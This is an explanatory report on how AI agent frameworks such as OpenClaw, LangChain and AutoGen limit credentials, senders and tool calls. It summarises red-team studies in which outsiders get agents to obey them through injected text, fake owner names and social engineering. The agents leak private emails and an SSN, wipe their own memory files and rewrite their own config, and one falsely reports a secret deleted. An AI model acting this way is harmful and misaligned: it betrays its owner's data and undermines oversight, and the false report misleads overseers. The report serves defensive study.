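GitHub has three main kinds of token for programs. The oldest, the classic personal access token, can reach every repository its user can. Its `repo` scope gives read and write access to all of them, including private ones, and no scope gives read-only access to private code.

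With a fine-grained personal access token, the user chooses which repositories it covers and sets each type of permission separately, to read or to read and write. The developer in the running example could create one for the public repository alone, with write access to issues but not to code. The assistant then couldn't use the token to access the private repository. It could still edit and close other issues, because GitHub has no separate permission for opening new ones, and anything it wrote in the public repository would be public.

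A fine-grained token applies the same permissions to every repository on its list. If the assistant needs to read code in the private repository and write issues in the public one, the owner has to create two tokens to keep those permissions separate. Even then, text can pass from one repository to the other through the model's context.

A GitHub App is a registered application with its own identity, which an owner installs on chosen repositories. It uses a private key to obtain installation tokens that last one hour, and it can limit a token to fewer repositories or permissions than the installation has. A framework could therefore get a token just for issues in one repository at the start of a task and let it expire afterwards. This is closer to permission for a single task than anything the other services described here offer. But the app's private key doesn't expire, and anyone who copies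 it can obtain tokens for the whole installation, so it has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

A personal access token can't limit an agent to reading one file within a repository, but a GitHub App can, through a permission that covers only files the app's developer has named. Rules on the repository can restrict changes, for example by requiring a person to review new code before it enters the main branch.

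### Other web APIs

Web services differ widely in how finely they divide access. Sending email through Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, requires a token with a specific permission. A user's token works only for domains in accounts that the token can act on. The payment company Stripe offers a secret key with full access to the account's API and restricted keys with separate read and write settings for each type of data.

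If a service offers only one all-purpose key, the owner can keep the key in a small program that sits between the agent and the service and forwards only certain requests. That program enforces the limits that the service's own permission system otherwise would, so it has to be just as reliable.

| Credential | Read or write | Part of the account | Recipient | Duration | Cannot restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
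| Gmail scopes | Read-only and send-only exist; drafting includes sending | Whole mailbox | Anyone | One-hour tokens, renewable | Sender, label, recipient |
| Microsoft Graph mail permissions | Reading, editing and sending are separate | Whole mailbox; administrators can choose mailboxes for some programs | Anyone | Short-lived tokens, renewable | Sender, folder, recipient |
| IMAP and SMTP login | IMAP reads and deletes; SMTP sends | Whole mailbox | Anyone | Until the owner revokes it | Folder, sender, recipient |
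| Proton Mail Bridge password | Reads and sends | All addresses, or separate mailboxes in split mode | Anyone | Until the Bridge session ends | Folder, sender, recipient |
| Proton SMTP token | Sends only | One address | Anyone | Until the owner deletes it | Recipient |
| Discord bot token | Viewing and posting are separate | Server and channel | Everyone who can view the channel | Until the owner resets it | Readers within a channel |
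| GitHub classic token | No read-only option for private code | All the user's repositories | Everyone who can view the repository | Expiry optional | Repository |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Separate for each type of data | Chosen repositories | Everyone who can view the repository | Set by the owner | File, individual issue |
| GitHub App installation token | Separate for each type of data | Chosen repositories, or named files in them | Everyone who can view the repository | One hour | Individual issue |
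| Scoped API token | By named permission | Depends on the service | Rarely limited | Often has an expiry date | Depends on the service |
| Single API key | Everything | Whole account | Anyone | Until the owner deletes it | Anything |

### One accountant's invoices

Suppose the developer wants the assistant to answer invoices from one accountant and do nothing else with email. The ideal permission would let it read messages from the accountant's address and send replies only to that address. None of the mail providers offers this, and the closest settings leave a good deal of excess authority:

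- In Gmail, the assistant needs `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. It can then also read every other message, including password-reset links and sign-in codes, and write to anyone. Google's own MCP server asks for more, because its setup includes `gmail.modify`.
- In Outlook, `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send` also open the whole mailbox and allow mail to anyone. If the owner is willing to send each reply by hand, `Mail.ReadWrite` alone takes away sending. But it lets the assistant delete any message and, until Microsoft's change takes effect, alter the bank details in the text of an invoice that has already arrived.
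- In Proton Mail, the owner can set up an address just for invoices and connect the assistant through Bridge in split mode. The assistant can read anything that arrives at that address and reply to anyone. The narrower SMTP token can't replace Bridge here, because the assistant has to read the invoices first.
- With an ordinary IMAP and SMTP login, the assistant can read and delete everything in the mailbox and send to anyone.

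The owner can limit access further by setting a rule in the main mailbox that forwards the accountant's messages to a second account, and giving the assistant a credential only for that account. A planted instruction then can't lead the assistant to the rest of the owner's mail. In an organisation that uses Microsoft 365, an administrator can get a similar result by limiting the program to a dedicated mailbox.

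Anyone who learns the second address can still write to it directly, and the forwarding rule relies on the mail system to catch forged senders. The assistant can also still send to any address. A connector can prevent this with a reply tool that has no recipient field and always writes to the accountant. But the token the tool uses still works for any recipient, so the limit holds only if the agent can't get at the token some other way.

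The mail providers also offer no permission that separates invoices from the accountant's other messages, so the model has to distinguish them while reading text that someone else wrote.

### Why so much authority is left over

Services designed these scopes for programs with fixed behaviour. Google still allows Gmail scopes only for approved uses, such as email programs in which people read and write their own mail. A reviewer can examine such a program and expect it to behave the same way next month. A newsletter tool with permission to send mail sends newsletters, but an agent with the same permission may send whatever the text in its context leads the model to write.

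Owners also have to give consent before they know everything the agent will be asked to do. The developer connects the mailbox once, perhaps so the agent can file a bug report, and months later the same grant covers a request about invoices. Short-lived tokens don't solve this, because an application with offline access to a Google account can renew them without asking the owner again. Microsoft describes the equivalent permission as access to data "even when users are not currently using the app".

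Another problem with email is that one read permission covers both strangers' messages and private ones. Anyone can send a message to a mailbox, so the permission that exposes the assistant to an attacker's instructions also gives it the bank statements and reset links that the attacker wants. Google's guide to its Gmail server advises against letting an AI application process mail from unverified sources. The developer can hardly follow that advice, because customers who report bugs are mostly strangers, and no Gmail scope excludes their messages. Researchers have built systems with finer rules, but mail providers don't offer those rules as permissions.

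Connectors can also request more access than an agent needs. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation tool n8n reports that a project needed only Gmail's sending scope, but Google detected requests to read, modify and fully control the mailbox. The user suspected that n8n's handling of Gmail credentials had added them. Requesting one large set of scopes for every feature is easier for a connector's developer than requesting a different set for each customer.

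### The case for broad permissions

Narrow permissions also have drawbacks. A general assistant is useful partly because its owner doesn't have to plan every task in advance. Someone who asks when a contract ends may not know whether the answer is in an email, an attachment or a calendar entry. If each sender and folder required a separate permission, the agent would repeatedly stop to ask for access, and it might wait all night for a reply. People who see many consent screens may also start approving them without reading them.

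Detailed rules are also easier to get wrong. An Exchange administrator can limit which mailboxes an agent can reach but leave in place an older grant that cancels the limit, and a Discord administrator can misjudge which permission override takes precedence. With a broad permission, it is at least clear that the agent can reach everything. Google says that agents in Workspace, its suite for organisations, can request access to all Google data by default, though an administrator can restrict them to specific scopes or block them.

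These arguments are stronger for reading than for sending or deleting. An owner often can't predict what an agent will have to look up, but usually knows whether a task involves writing to someone. Most tasks need few outgoing messages, so approving each one adds little work, and an attacker has much more trouble getting anything out of the mailbox if the agent can't send or post text. Microsoft's permissions let an owner allow reading and drafting but not sending. In Gmail, any scope that lets an agent save drafts also lets it send them, so the owner has to rely on the connector or an approval prompt to prevent sending.

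## Who is allowed to give the agent orders?

A token gives the same access no matter who prompted the request, so the framework has to determine whose orders to accept. OpenClaw's gateway does this by applying rules for each messaging service before the model runs.

### Direct messages

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages:

- `pairing` is the default on most services. An unknown sender gets a code, and the gateway ignores the sender's messages until the owner approves the request.
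- `allowlist` admits only senders on a list and offers strangers no way to ask for access.
- `open` admits anyone, but only if the owner also adds a wildcard to the list.
- `disabled` ignores all direct messages.

A pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*. Each account the bot uses can have only three requests pending at a time. Ordinary code enforces pairing, so a stranger can't persuade the model to skip it. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* says the stranger's message never reaches the model. However, a few workplace chat services, such as ClickClack, admit every member of the workspace by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

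Approving someone for direct messages in OpenClaw doesn't admit them to group channels, but it can unexpectedly make them the command owner, a separate role that can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. This happens when the pairing request is approved from the command line and nobody holds the role yet. A developer who tests a new bot by approving a colleague first in this way would make the colleague its command owner. The graphical control panel avoids this by offering the role as a separate checkbox.

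By default, OpenClaw puts everyone who passes the check in one shared conversation, so that an owner can start a task on a phone and continue it on a laptop. If two people are approved, the model has both people's messages in its context and can repeat one person's to the other. The `dmScope` setting gives each sender a separate conversation, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends it when it detects several people writing to the bot.

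### Servers, channels and mentions

According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the gateway runs up to three checks on messages in group channels, in this order: whether the owner allows group messages at all, whether this group and sender are on the lists, and whether the message mentions the bot. On Discord, a reply to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention.

The sender list is optional on Discord. If the developer allows the support server but lists no users or roles, anyone who can post in an allowed channel can start the agent by mentioning it, which is the purpose of a support bot. OpenClaw's *Discord access control* warns that the channel list can also surprise owners, because the bot works in every channel it can see until the owner lists one, and then it works only in listed channels.

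An owner can also tie access to Discord's own permissions, for example by letting anyone who can view the `#maintainers` channel send the bot direct messages. The gateway checks the sender's permissions with Discord each time and denies access if the lookup fails. The owner doesn't have to maintain a second list, but anyone who can assign roles on the server can decide who commands the agent.

### Whose text does the model read?

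The sender rules determine who can start the agent. They don't determine whose words the model reads once it is running.

Suppose a stranger posts in the support channel that the bot's next answer should include notes from the private repository. The message doesn't @mention the bot, so the gateway doesn't run the model, but it keeps the message as context. An hour later, the owner @mentions the bot and asks for a summary of the discussion. The model now reads the stranger's message in a turn the owner started, with the tools OpenClaw makes available to the owner.

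OpenClaw can give different senders different tools. Its *Hardened baselines* explains that the tools depend on who started the turn, and that these limits "do not authenticate or sanitize other content" in the prompt, such as quoted messages, attachments and fetched pages.

A setting called `contextVisibility` can remove some of that content. By default the model gets chat history, quotes and forwarded messages from everyone. The owner can restrict this to senders on the allowlist, with or without an exception for a message that someone explicitly quotes. The filter covers only text that the chat service supplies, so a customer's email or a web page still gets through. It also creates a problem for a support bot, because it removes the strangers' messages that the owner wants summarised.

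### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says these controls assume that each gateway serves one trust boundary, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority to use them. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

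This model trusts everyone on the sender list with everything the agent can reach. Separate conversations and per-sender tool limits help with privacy and reduce accidents, but OpenClaw doesn't claim that they protect users from one another when some are hostile. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent's conversations on the same gateway. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance gave the example of a Slack workspace in which everyone can message the bot. If the agent holds sensitive credentials or files, any of those people may be able to get data out through its tools.

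The project expects most failures to be simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises deciding first who can talk to the bot, then where the bot can act, and assuming that someone can manipulate the model anyway.

The same assumption determines which security reports the maintainers accept. They normally close the following as "not vulnerabilities by design":

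- prompt injection that doesn't also get past a policy, a login or the sandbox
- attacks that assume mutually hostile people share one machine or configuration
- an authenticated operator's ability to list conversations and read chat history on a shared gateway
- a lack of per-user authorization, where the report treats a session key as a credential (OpenClaw uses the key only to route messages to the right conversation)
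- agents' default ability to see each other's sessions and message each other
- missing web protections on a gateway that only programs on the same machine can reach
- missing signature checks on a type of incoming Discord request that OpenClaw doesn't have
- the absence of a separate approval for every command on a paired device, such as a laptop that the gateway controls
- automatic approval of a device after the gateway has confirmed its key through the operator's own login on it
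- an optional setting, off by default, that approves new devices from chosen network addresses

Several of these exclusions are uncontroversial because they concern things that don't exist or that an owner must switch on. The first two matter more. If a researcher shows that a stranger's message can make the agent send out a private file, the maintainers don't count that as an OpenClaw vulnerability, even though the file still leaks. They reason that a model can always be manipulated, so a bug is a failure in the code meant to limit the damage.

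Failures in the sender checks count as vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 compared Discord allowlist entries with display names instead of fixed user IDs. Discord users can change their display names, so an outsider could copy a name on the list and reach the agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.24 that let a program with limited gateway access rewrite the allowlists, which only an administrator should be able to do.

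### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens when outsiders can message OpenClaw agents. They set up six agents on two Discord servers in early 2026 and invited colleagues to attack them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a ProtonMail account and memory files that lasted between conversations. The agents had unrestricted access to a shell, the interface for running commands on a computer, and in some cases administrator rights. The researchers put no limits on the agents' tools, and the agents could rewrite their own operating instructions. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

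Each agent had an owner, and everyone else was an outsider. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, so most actions began with a message from a person. The paper presents eleven cases where something went wrong and five where an attack failed.

#### Obeying outsiders

Doug and Mira did most of what one outsider asked, including running shell commands, creating and transferring files, and revealing file contents, though none of it served their owner. When another outsider asked for a meeting with the owner, Doug became suspicious and refused to arrange it, but disclosed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

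Ash disclosed much more. A researcher told it a story about lost emails, rejected its suggestions, accused it of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. The researcher then asked for a table of all recent emails, saying it would be faster to filter a list. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and internal message IDs, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash supplied the bodies of nine unrelated emails.

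The researchers tested whether an agent would protect sensitive details that nobody had marked as secret. They created a fictional owner for Jarvis and planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical information in ordinary correspondence. Jarvis refused an outsider's direct request for the Social Security number. When the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed everything, including the number.

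A check on the sender would have stopped both requests, since the outsider had no right to any of the owner's mail. Jarvis's refusal depended on how the request was worded. Asking for a Social Security number looks dangerous by itself, but asking a mail assistant for an email looks routine.

Outsiders could also damage the owner's systems. One researcher told Ash a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole mail setup. It asked the researcher for confirmation and went ahead when the researcher agreed. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on Proton's website.

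In another case, Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of the researchers used this to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash removed names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. Its owner then told it that the server was Ash's, and it immediately agreed to stay. The model gave weight to the owner's instruction, but only once the owner intervened.

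#### Impersonating the owner

In the impersonation case, an outsider had been asking Ash for information about other people, and Ash had stopped cooperating. The outsider then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused.

The outsider then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the outsider as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It began preparing to shut itself down, wiped or overwrote the files that held its memory and instructions, and took on a new name and a new administrator.

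After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to get Ash to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person. Within minutes, several people in the lab were asking about the message.

#### Attacks that failed

Outsiders failed to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents. They hid the instructions in encoded text and in an image, and they sent fake configuration commands and fake administrator tags. The agent decoded the hidden text but refused to follow it, and it rejected more than 14 variations of the fake tags. An agent also refused to forge the sender of an email, no matter how the researcher reframed the request.

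Jarvis, which had disclosed the Social Security number, refused to alter a bank account number in the stored emails. The outsider pointed out that Jarvis could access the mail server's files, but the agent would only work with the mail through the normal interface.

Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both rejected the claim and then asked the Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, but an impostor would have confirmed this too. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider this defence weaker than it looked.

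In the last failure, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug described the request as social engineering, and Mira adopted the stricter policy in its replies.

#### How far the results reach

The study shows that these failures can happen, since one successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness. It can't show how often they happen because the researchers didn't record every failed attempt, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Several of the researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before someone thought of opening a new channel.

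The results also don't show which model is safer. Ash and Jarvis, on Kimi K2.5, produced the worst disclosures, but they faced different people and different requests than Doug and Mira did. Some details may also change, because the Agents of Chaos website has a *Suggestions* page that collects proposed corrections from a check of the paper against the original logs. One category is for claims that the logs contradict.

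The configuration made serious damage more likely. With a narrower set of tools, Ash could not have deleted its files even after believing the false "Chris". In another case, an outsider controlled Ash through an editable document on GitHub, which involved planted content as well as a failure to recognise who had authority.

### Checked identity and apparent identity

Ash had the information it needed to detect the impostor, because an account's Discord user ID stays the same when its display name changes. The model compared the IDs in one channel but not in the other. If the gateway had compared the sender's ID with the owner's, the result would have been the same in both channels.

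| Evidence of identity | What evaluates it | How an outsider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved pairing request | Gateway code | Persuade the owner to approve, or take over an approved account |
| Discord user ID on an allowlist | Gateway code | Take over the account |
| Display name on an allowlist | Gateway code | Change a display name |
| Name and tone in a conversation | The model | Change a display name and write plausibly |
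| Claim of authority in an email | The model | Write a convincing email |

An identity check in code runs consistently, but it also has to rely on something that an outsider can't change. The allowlist flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.7 was in such a check, and a copied display name passed it every time. OpenClaw now matches Discord users by ID unless the owner turns on a setting named `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. A user ID only identifies an account, so if someone steals the owner's Discord login, the gateway will accept the thief's orders, just as Doug and Mira would have.

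Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the model can compare it with the sender's in any channel. This gives the model better evidence but still relies on it to make the comparison, which it may skip or let an urgent message override.

OpenClaw's code determines whether a sender is the owner. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for how agents handle authorization, found that the April 2026 version used the result to withhold certain tools from other senders but didn't pass the result to the model. OpenClaw also loaded the same background files for every sender, including those about the owner and the agent's memories. The maintainers closed a report about this as "not planned".

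*SudoBench* goes further and concludes that no stable identifier for the sender reached the model. That is hard to reconcile with Ash's comparison of user IDs two months earlier, and according to its current documentation, OpenClaw passes the sender's identity to the agent in groups. The narrower finding still matters because the model can have the owner's private notes in its context when it replies to a stranger, and it can repeat them even if the owner-only tools are unavailable for that request.

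*Harness-MU* (2026) describes a different design for agents with several users. A planning step receives each user's authorization as a fact, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the conversation. The planner decides whether to share a resource with each user or politely decline, then passes a short note to the model that writes the replies. The note must not contain the protected information or reveal who else has access. Leaks are still possible because the planner is itself a language model and may not follow these rules.

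### Are the owners to blame?

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, has objected to *Agents of Chaos*. According to *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, a set of notes on a talk he gave, he complained that the researchers ignored OpenClaw's security guidance and ran the agents in a non-default "sudo mode" without disclosing it.

The second charge is wrong, since the paper states that the agents had unrestricted shell access and, in some cases, administrator rights. That shell access wasn't unusual, because OpenClaw's default for a single trusted owner lets the agent run commands on the host without approval prompts. The first charge is fairer, because Shapira and colleagues gave twenty people permission to attack shared agents, an arrangement that OpenClaw's trust model rules out. Their results are therefore poor evidence about an agent that only its owner can message.

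According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger also argues that a severity score means little unless you know how someone has deployed the gateway, and he advises owners to restrict who can give instructions and to sandbox shared agents. Considering the deployment is a reasonable way to sort bug reports. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), noted in its *Case Study* (2026) that a vulnerability tracker listed more than 400 OpenClaw flaws by late April. Many of these flaws may not affect an owner whose gateway is private.

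IMDA is more worried about how people use the software. It warns that an OpenClaw agent in a shared channel may accept instructions from any participant, and recommends limiting who can post there and requiring human approval for some actions. The current documentation includes sender lists and per-sender tool limits, so IMDA overstates the problem when it describes OpenClaw as lacking fine-grained permissions for individual users. But an owner has to set those limits up, and the OpenClaw project doesn't treat them as a barrier between hostile users.

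OpenClaw's guidance also makes shared use look more ordinary than the trust model does. It calls an open room of trusted colleagues, family or friends "a normal deployment", which fits the trust model. But its page on groups also recommends a single agent for "personal DMs + public groups", with full tools in private messages and a sandbox with fewer tools in the groups. The page says this "works well", although the private messages and the groups share one agent and its memory. An owner who reads only that page could reasonably conclude that a public channel is a supported use, and the maintainers would be partly to blame.

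Keeping strangers out of Discord wouldn't have prevented every failure in the study. The outsider who got Ash to reset its mail setup contacted it by email, which pairing codes don't cover.

The developer with a public support channel would need to run two gateways to follow the trust model. The public gateway would have its own accounts and no access to the owner's mailbox or private repository, and the private one would answer only the owner. The public bot could then no longer look up a customer's earlier email, so the owner would have to pass on anything it needed from the mailbox.

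## What does the framework check before it carries out a tool call?

Even after an accepted sender has started the agent, a sentence in a stranger's email can lead the model to produce a harmful tool call. The framework can refuse the call at several points. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, OpenClaw first determines which tools the model has, then whether the call runs on the owner's machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Last, it determines whether a person has to approve the call. As with pairing codes, ordinary code makes these decisions, so a planted sentence can't override them.

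OpenClaw owners can list tools to allow or deny, and a denial overrides an allowance. If an allowlist matches no working tool, OpenClaw stops the run before it calls the model, because a model without tools might invent their results. The lists match tools by name, so denying `write` but allowing `exec`, the tool that runs shell commands, doesn't make the agent read-only, because a shell command can also write files. The sandbox, rather than these lists, limits what a command can do.

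Beyond the schema check, some frameworks let the developer add rules about the values of a call's arguments. With LangChain, the developer in the running example could let `create_issue` run without review for the public repository but pause for a person's decision on any other. LangChain checks the rule again when the agent resumes after the person answers. If the rule no longer requires review by then, the tool runs even if the person rejected the call, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*. A simple rule like this can check the repository's name but not whether the issue's text contains something private.

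### Which controls are on?

LangChain can pause a tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. But the developer has to add the component that does this, list the tools it covers and set up storage for the paused run. Any tool missing from the list runs immediately. LangGraph, a companion library in which developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph, provides the underlying pause mechanism, and the developer decides where to put the pauses.

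| Framework | Controls available | If nobody sets them up |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Tools chosen per agent, approval component, rules on arguments | Registered tools run without asking, with the application's own access |
| LangGraph | Fixed routes between steps, pauses for a person | The graph runs without pausing |
| AutoGen | Tools chosen per agent, supervising agents, code execution in a container | The developer must choose where code runs; approval is extra |
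| OpenClaw | Tool lists, five command modes, sandbox | Commands run on the host without approval, and the sandbox is off |

Early versions of AutoGen, Microsoft's library for teams of cooperating agents, ran model-written code directly on the host machine. According to Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024), version 0.2.8 made a Docker container, a common form of sandbox, the default. After a later rewrite, developers had to choose an execution environment themselves. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, from an early version of the rewrite, recommends Docker but doesn't enforce it, and the agent runs any code block it finds in a message without an approval step.

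Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, lets developers require approval for every tool on an MCP server or only for some, as *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* shows. AutoGen now receives only fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*.

Finished products often have stricter defaults than libraries. LangChain's coding agent, Deep Agents Code, asks before it edits files, runs shell commands or makes web requests, according to LangChain's *Approval modes*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs local tasks in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*. The makers of a coding agent know its tools and can expect a user to be present, but the makers of a library can't know which of a developer's functions are dangerous or whether anyone will be there to answer an approval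 prompt.

### OpenClaw's defaults and the reasons for them

OpenClaw is a finished product too, but its defaults are looser. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands on the host:

- `deny` blocks them all.
- `allowlist` runs only listed commands.
- `ask` runs listed commands and asks a person about the rest.
- `auto` has a reviewer model consider the rest first.
- `full` runs everything without ordinary prompts.

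The default is equivalent to `full`. The sandbox is also off, so a command runs with all the access of the gateway's operating-system account. If the developer runs the gateway on a laptop under their usual login, an instruction planted in a customer's email could lead the agent to read a local copy of the private code with no approval prompt.

Under the defaults described in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent with the message tool can also send to other conversations and other chat services. A task that starts in a private web chat can therefore end with a post in a public Discord channel. When the project was called Clawdbot, it blocked messages from one service to another unless the owner allowed them, according to Clawdbot's *docs*. Upgrading applies the new default to owners who never changed the setting, so anyone who relied on the old restriction has to turn it back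 on.

OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative", which is a fair description of incoming access but not of what the agent can do once it is running.

The OpenClaw project calls running commands without approval "intentional UX" for a single trusted operator. OpenClaw is meant to serve as a personal assistant on a laptop or, with different settings, as a locked-down team system. The project lists the missing sandbox and approvals first among the limits of its security claims. It has considered making `auto` the default, but for now it is opt-in. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the product should protect people "without taking away operator choice".

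These are good reasons to trust the owner's own requests, but the defaults fit poorly with OpenClaw's advice to assume that someone can manipulate the model. An owner may reasonably find constant approval prompts unbearable, but a sandbox can restrict the agent without them.

Even with the sandbox on, `non-main` mode leaves the owner's main conversation on the host and isolates only the others, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*. This protects the host against strangers in a Discord channel but not against an email that the agent reads in the main conversation.

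### A list of protected settings that fell behind

OpenClaw's configuration controls most of these checks, so an agent that can change the configuration can remove them. In versions before 2026.4.23, the agent could change it with the `gateway` tool. OpenClaw reserved this tool for the owner, but a task that the owner starts can still bring in text from a stranger. The developers therefore manually maintained a list of settings that the model must not change.

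OpenClaw's developers added settings to the program faster than they updated the list of settings the model was barred from changing. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) reports that a manipulated model could change settings for command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. The changes survived a restart, so one planted instruction could weaken the agent for every later task.

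The maintainers rated the flaw high severity even though only the owner could use the tool. They usually close reports that show only prompt injection, but here the model could get past a boundary that the code was supposed to enforce.

The framework's developers replaced the list of settings the agent can't change with a short list of those it can, mainly prompt and model settings and the rules on when a mention starts the agent. If a developer forgets to list a new setting, the agent now can't change it, whereas under the old list it could have done so without anyone noticing.

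In the current version, the `gateway` tool can't write to the configuration. The agent has to request changes through another tool, which accepts only defined operations. Under the default permission level, OpenClaw carries out permitted changes without asking for approval. Only restricted sessions need a person to approve them.

A list of permitted commands can fail because the same command can be written in many ways. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January and April 2026, and placed 77 of them in the component that decides which commands can run. Many of those 77 arose because the component identified commands by analysing their text. An allowlist's reliability therefore depends on how accurately the program interprets shell commands, whereas a sandbox restricts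 a command's effects however it is written.

### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, ran the same twelve attacks against LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The researchers kept the goals, inputs and success criteria as similar as the frameworks allowed, and first confirmed that each agent could do the harmless version of its task. They counted an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect occurred, so proposing a bad command was not enough.

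| Attack | Result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's request | LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw opened a secret file for one of four wordings; AutoGen didn't | Nothing in those three |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | Same result | Nothing in those three |
| Combining permitted tools to copy a secret | All four opened the secret file | Nothing |
| Deleting a directory through the shell | No damage | Approval step in LangChain; the model's refusal in the others |
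| Encoded instruction passed to a component with more access | Three created the attacker's file; LangChain got the file name wrong | Nothing |
| Redirecting a file link after the path check | All four read a private file | Nothing |
| File path leading out of the permitted folder | Blocked in all four | Path checks; sandbox in OpenClaw |
| Remote-control command passed between agents | Reached the agent with shell access but didn't run | Detector for such commands |
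| False claims in the conversation | Repeated in 67% to 93% of answers | Nothing |
| False claims in long-term memory | Repeated in 45% to 49% of answers | Nothing |
| Forged delegation from one agent to another | All four revealed a secret without a check, none with one | Check on the delegating agent's authority |
| Invented approval from a reviewer | All four acted on it without a check, none with one | Separate authorization record |

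The wording that worked in the first two experiments presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. Crude attempts to override earlier instructions always failed. No agent put the secret in its final answer, but three opened a file that the task didn't require, and an agent that also had a sending tool could have passed on the file's contents.

The shell experiment provides the most evidence about approval prompts. In LangChain, the model adopted the attacker's commands, and the approval step stopped them before they reached the host. In the other three frameworks, the model refused, so the experiment didn't test their execution controls.

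The two file experiments are consistent with each other. Checking a path stops an agent from leaving its folder, but if the framework checks the path first and opens the file later, an attacker can change where a link leads in between. The framework therefore has to check the file it actually opens. The detector that caught the remote-control command recognises dangerous commands by their form, so it may be fragile for the reason Suwansathit and colleagues give.

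The results don't support a ranking of frameworks, and Lazer and colleagues don't offer one. Many of the successful defences were checks that the researchers wrote or switched on. For example, OpenClaw blocked the bad file path because of its sandbox, so the result doesn't apply to a default installation. Outside the memory experiments, the paper reports verdicts rather than success rates, so differences between frameworks are weak evidence.

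The results are also limited by the use of gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 as a small, cheap model. A current model might refuse to open the secret file or notice a forged approval. In the long-term memory experiment, gpt-4o-mini answered only 24% to 33% of questions correctly even without poisoned records. The findings that depend on code should hold for longer. A stronger model that reads a report through a redirected link will still get the private file, and a delegation check will still reject a forged request, however convincing it is.

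### What an approval prompt shows

OpenClaw can show approval prompts in Slack, Telegram or iMessage, with options to allow the command once, allow it always or deny it. If the prompt can't reach anyone, OpenClaw denies the command by default.

The command that runs must be the one the person approved. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the framework records the exact command, the folder and, where possible, a fingerprint of the script, and refuses to run the command if any of these change after approval. It also refuses if it can't identify the script that the command would run.

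Human approval helps only if the person understands what they are approving. An approval prompt can name a script without showing its contents. Similarly, a person may approve a long, ordinary-looking email or GitHub issue without noticing a private paragraph near the end. If the application shows the model's summary of an action instead of the actual arguments, a planted instruction can influence the summary too. A prompt that shows only the proposed call also doesn't show whose text led the model to make it, which is the most useful clue.

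"Always allow" is easy to misjudge because its scope varies. For a shell command, OpenClaw now limits the approval to the same arguments in the same folder. Approvals saved before version 2026.8.1 didn't include the folder and stop working after an upgrade. For an MCP tool in a session that runs on Codex, the approval covers that tool with any arguments. If the developer chose "always allow" for `create_issue` after reading one harmless bug report, the agent could later open an issue with any text in any repository that the token covers.

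An agent that can control the screen might approve its own request. On macOS, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control software, and OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer control when the owner doesn't trust the model.

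### How often people say yes

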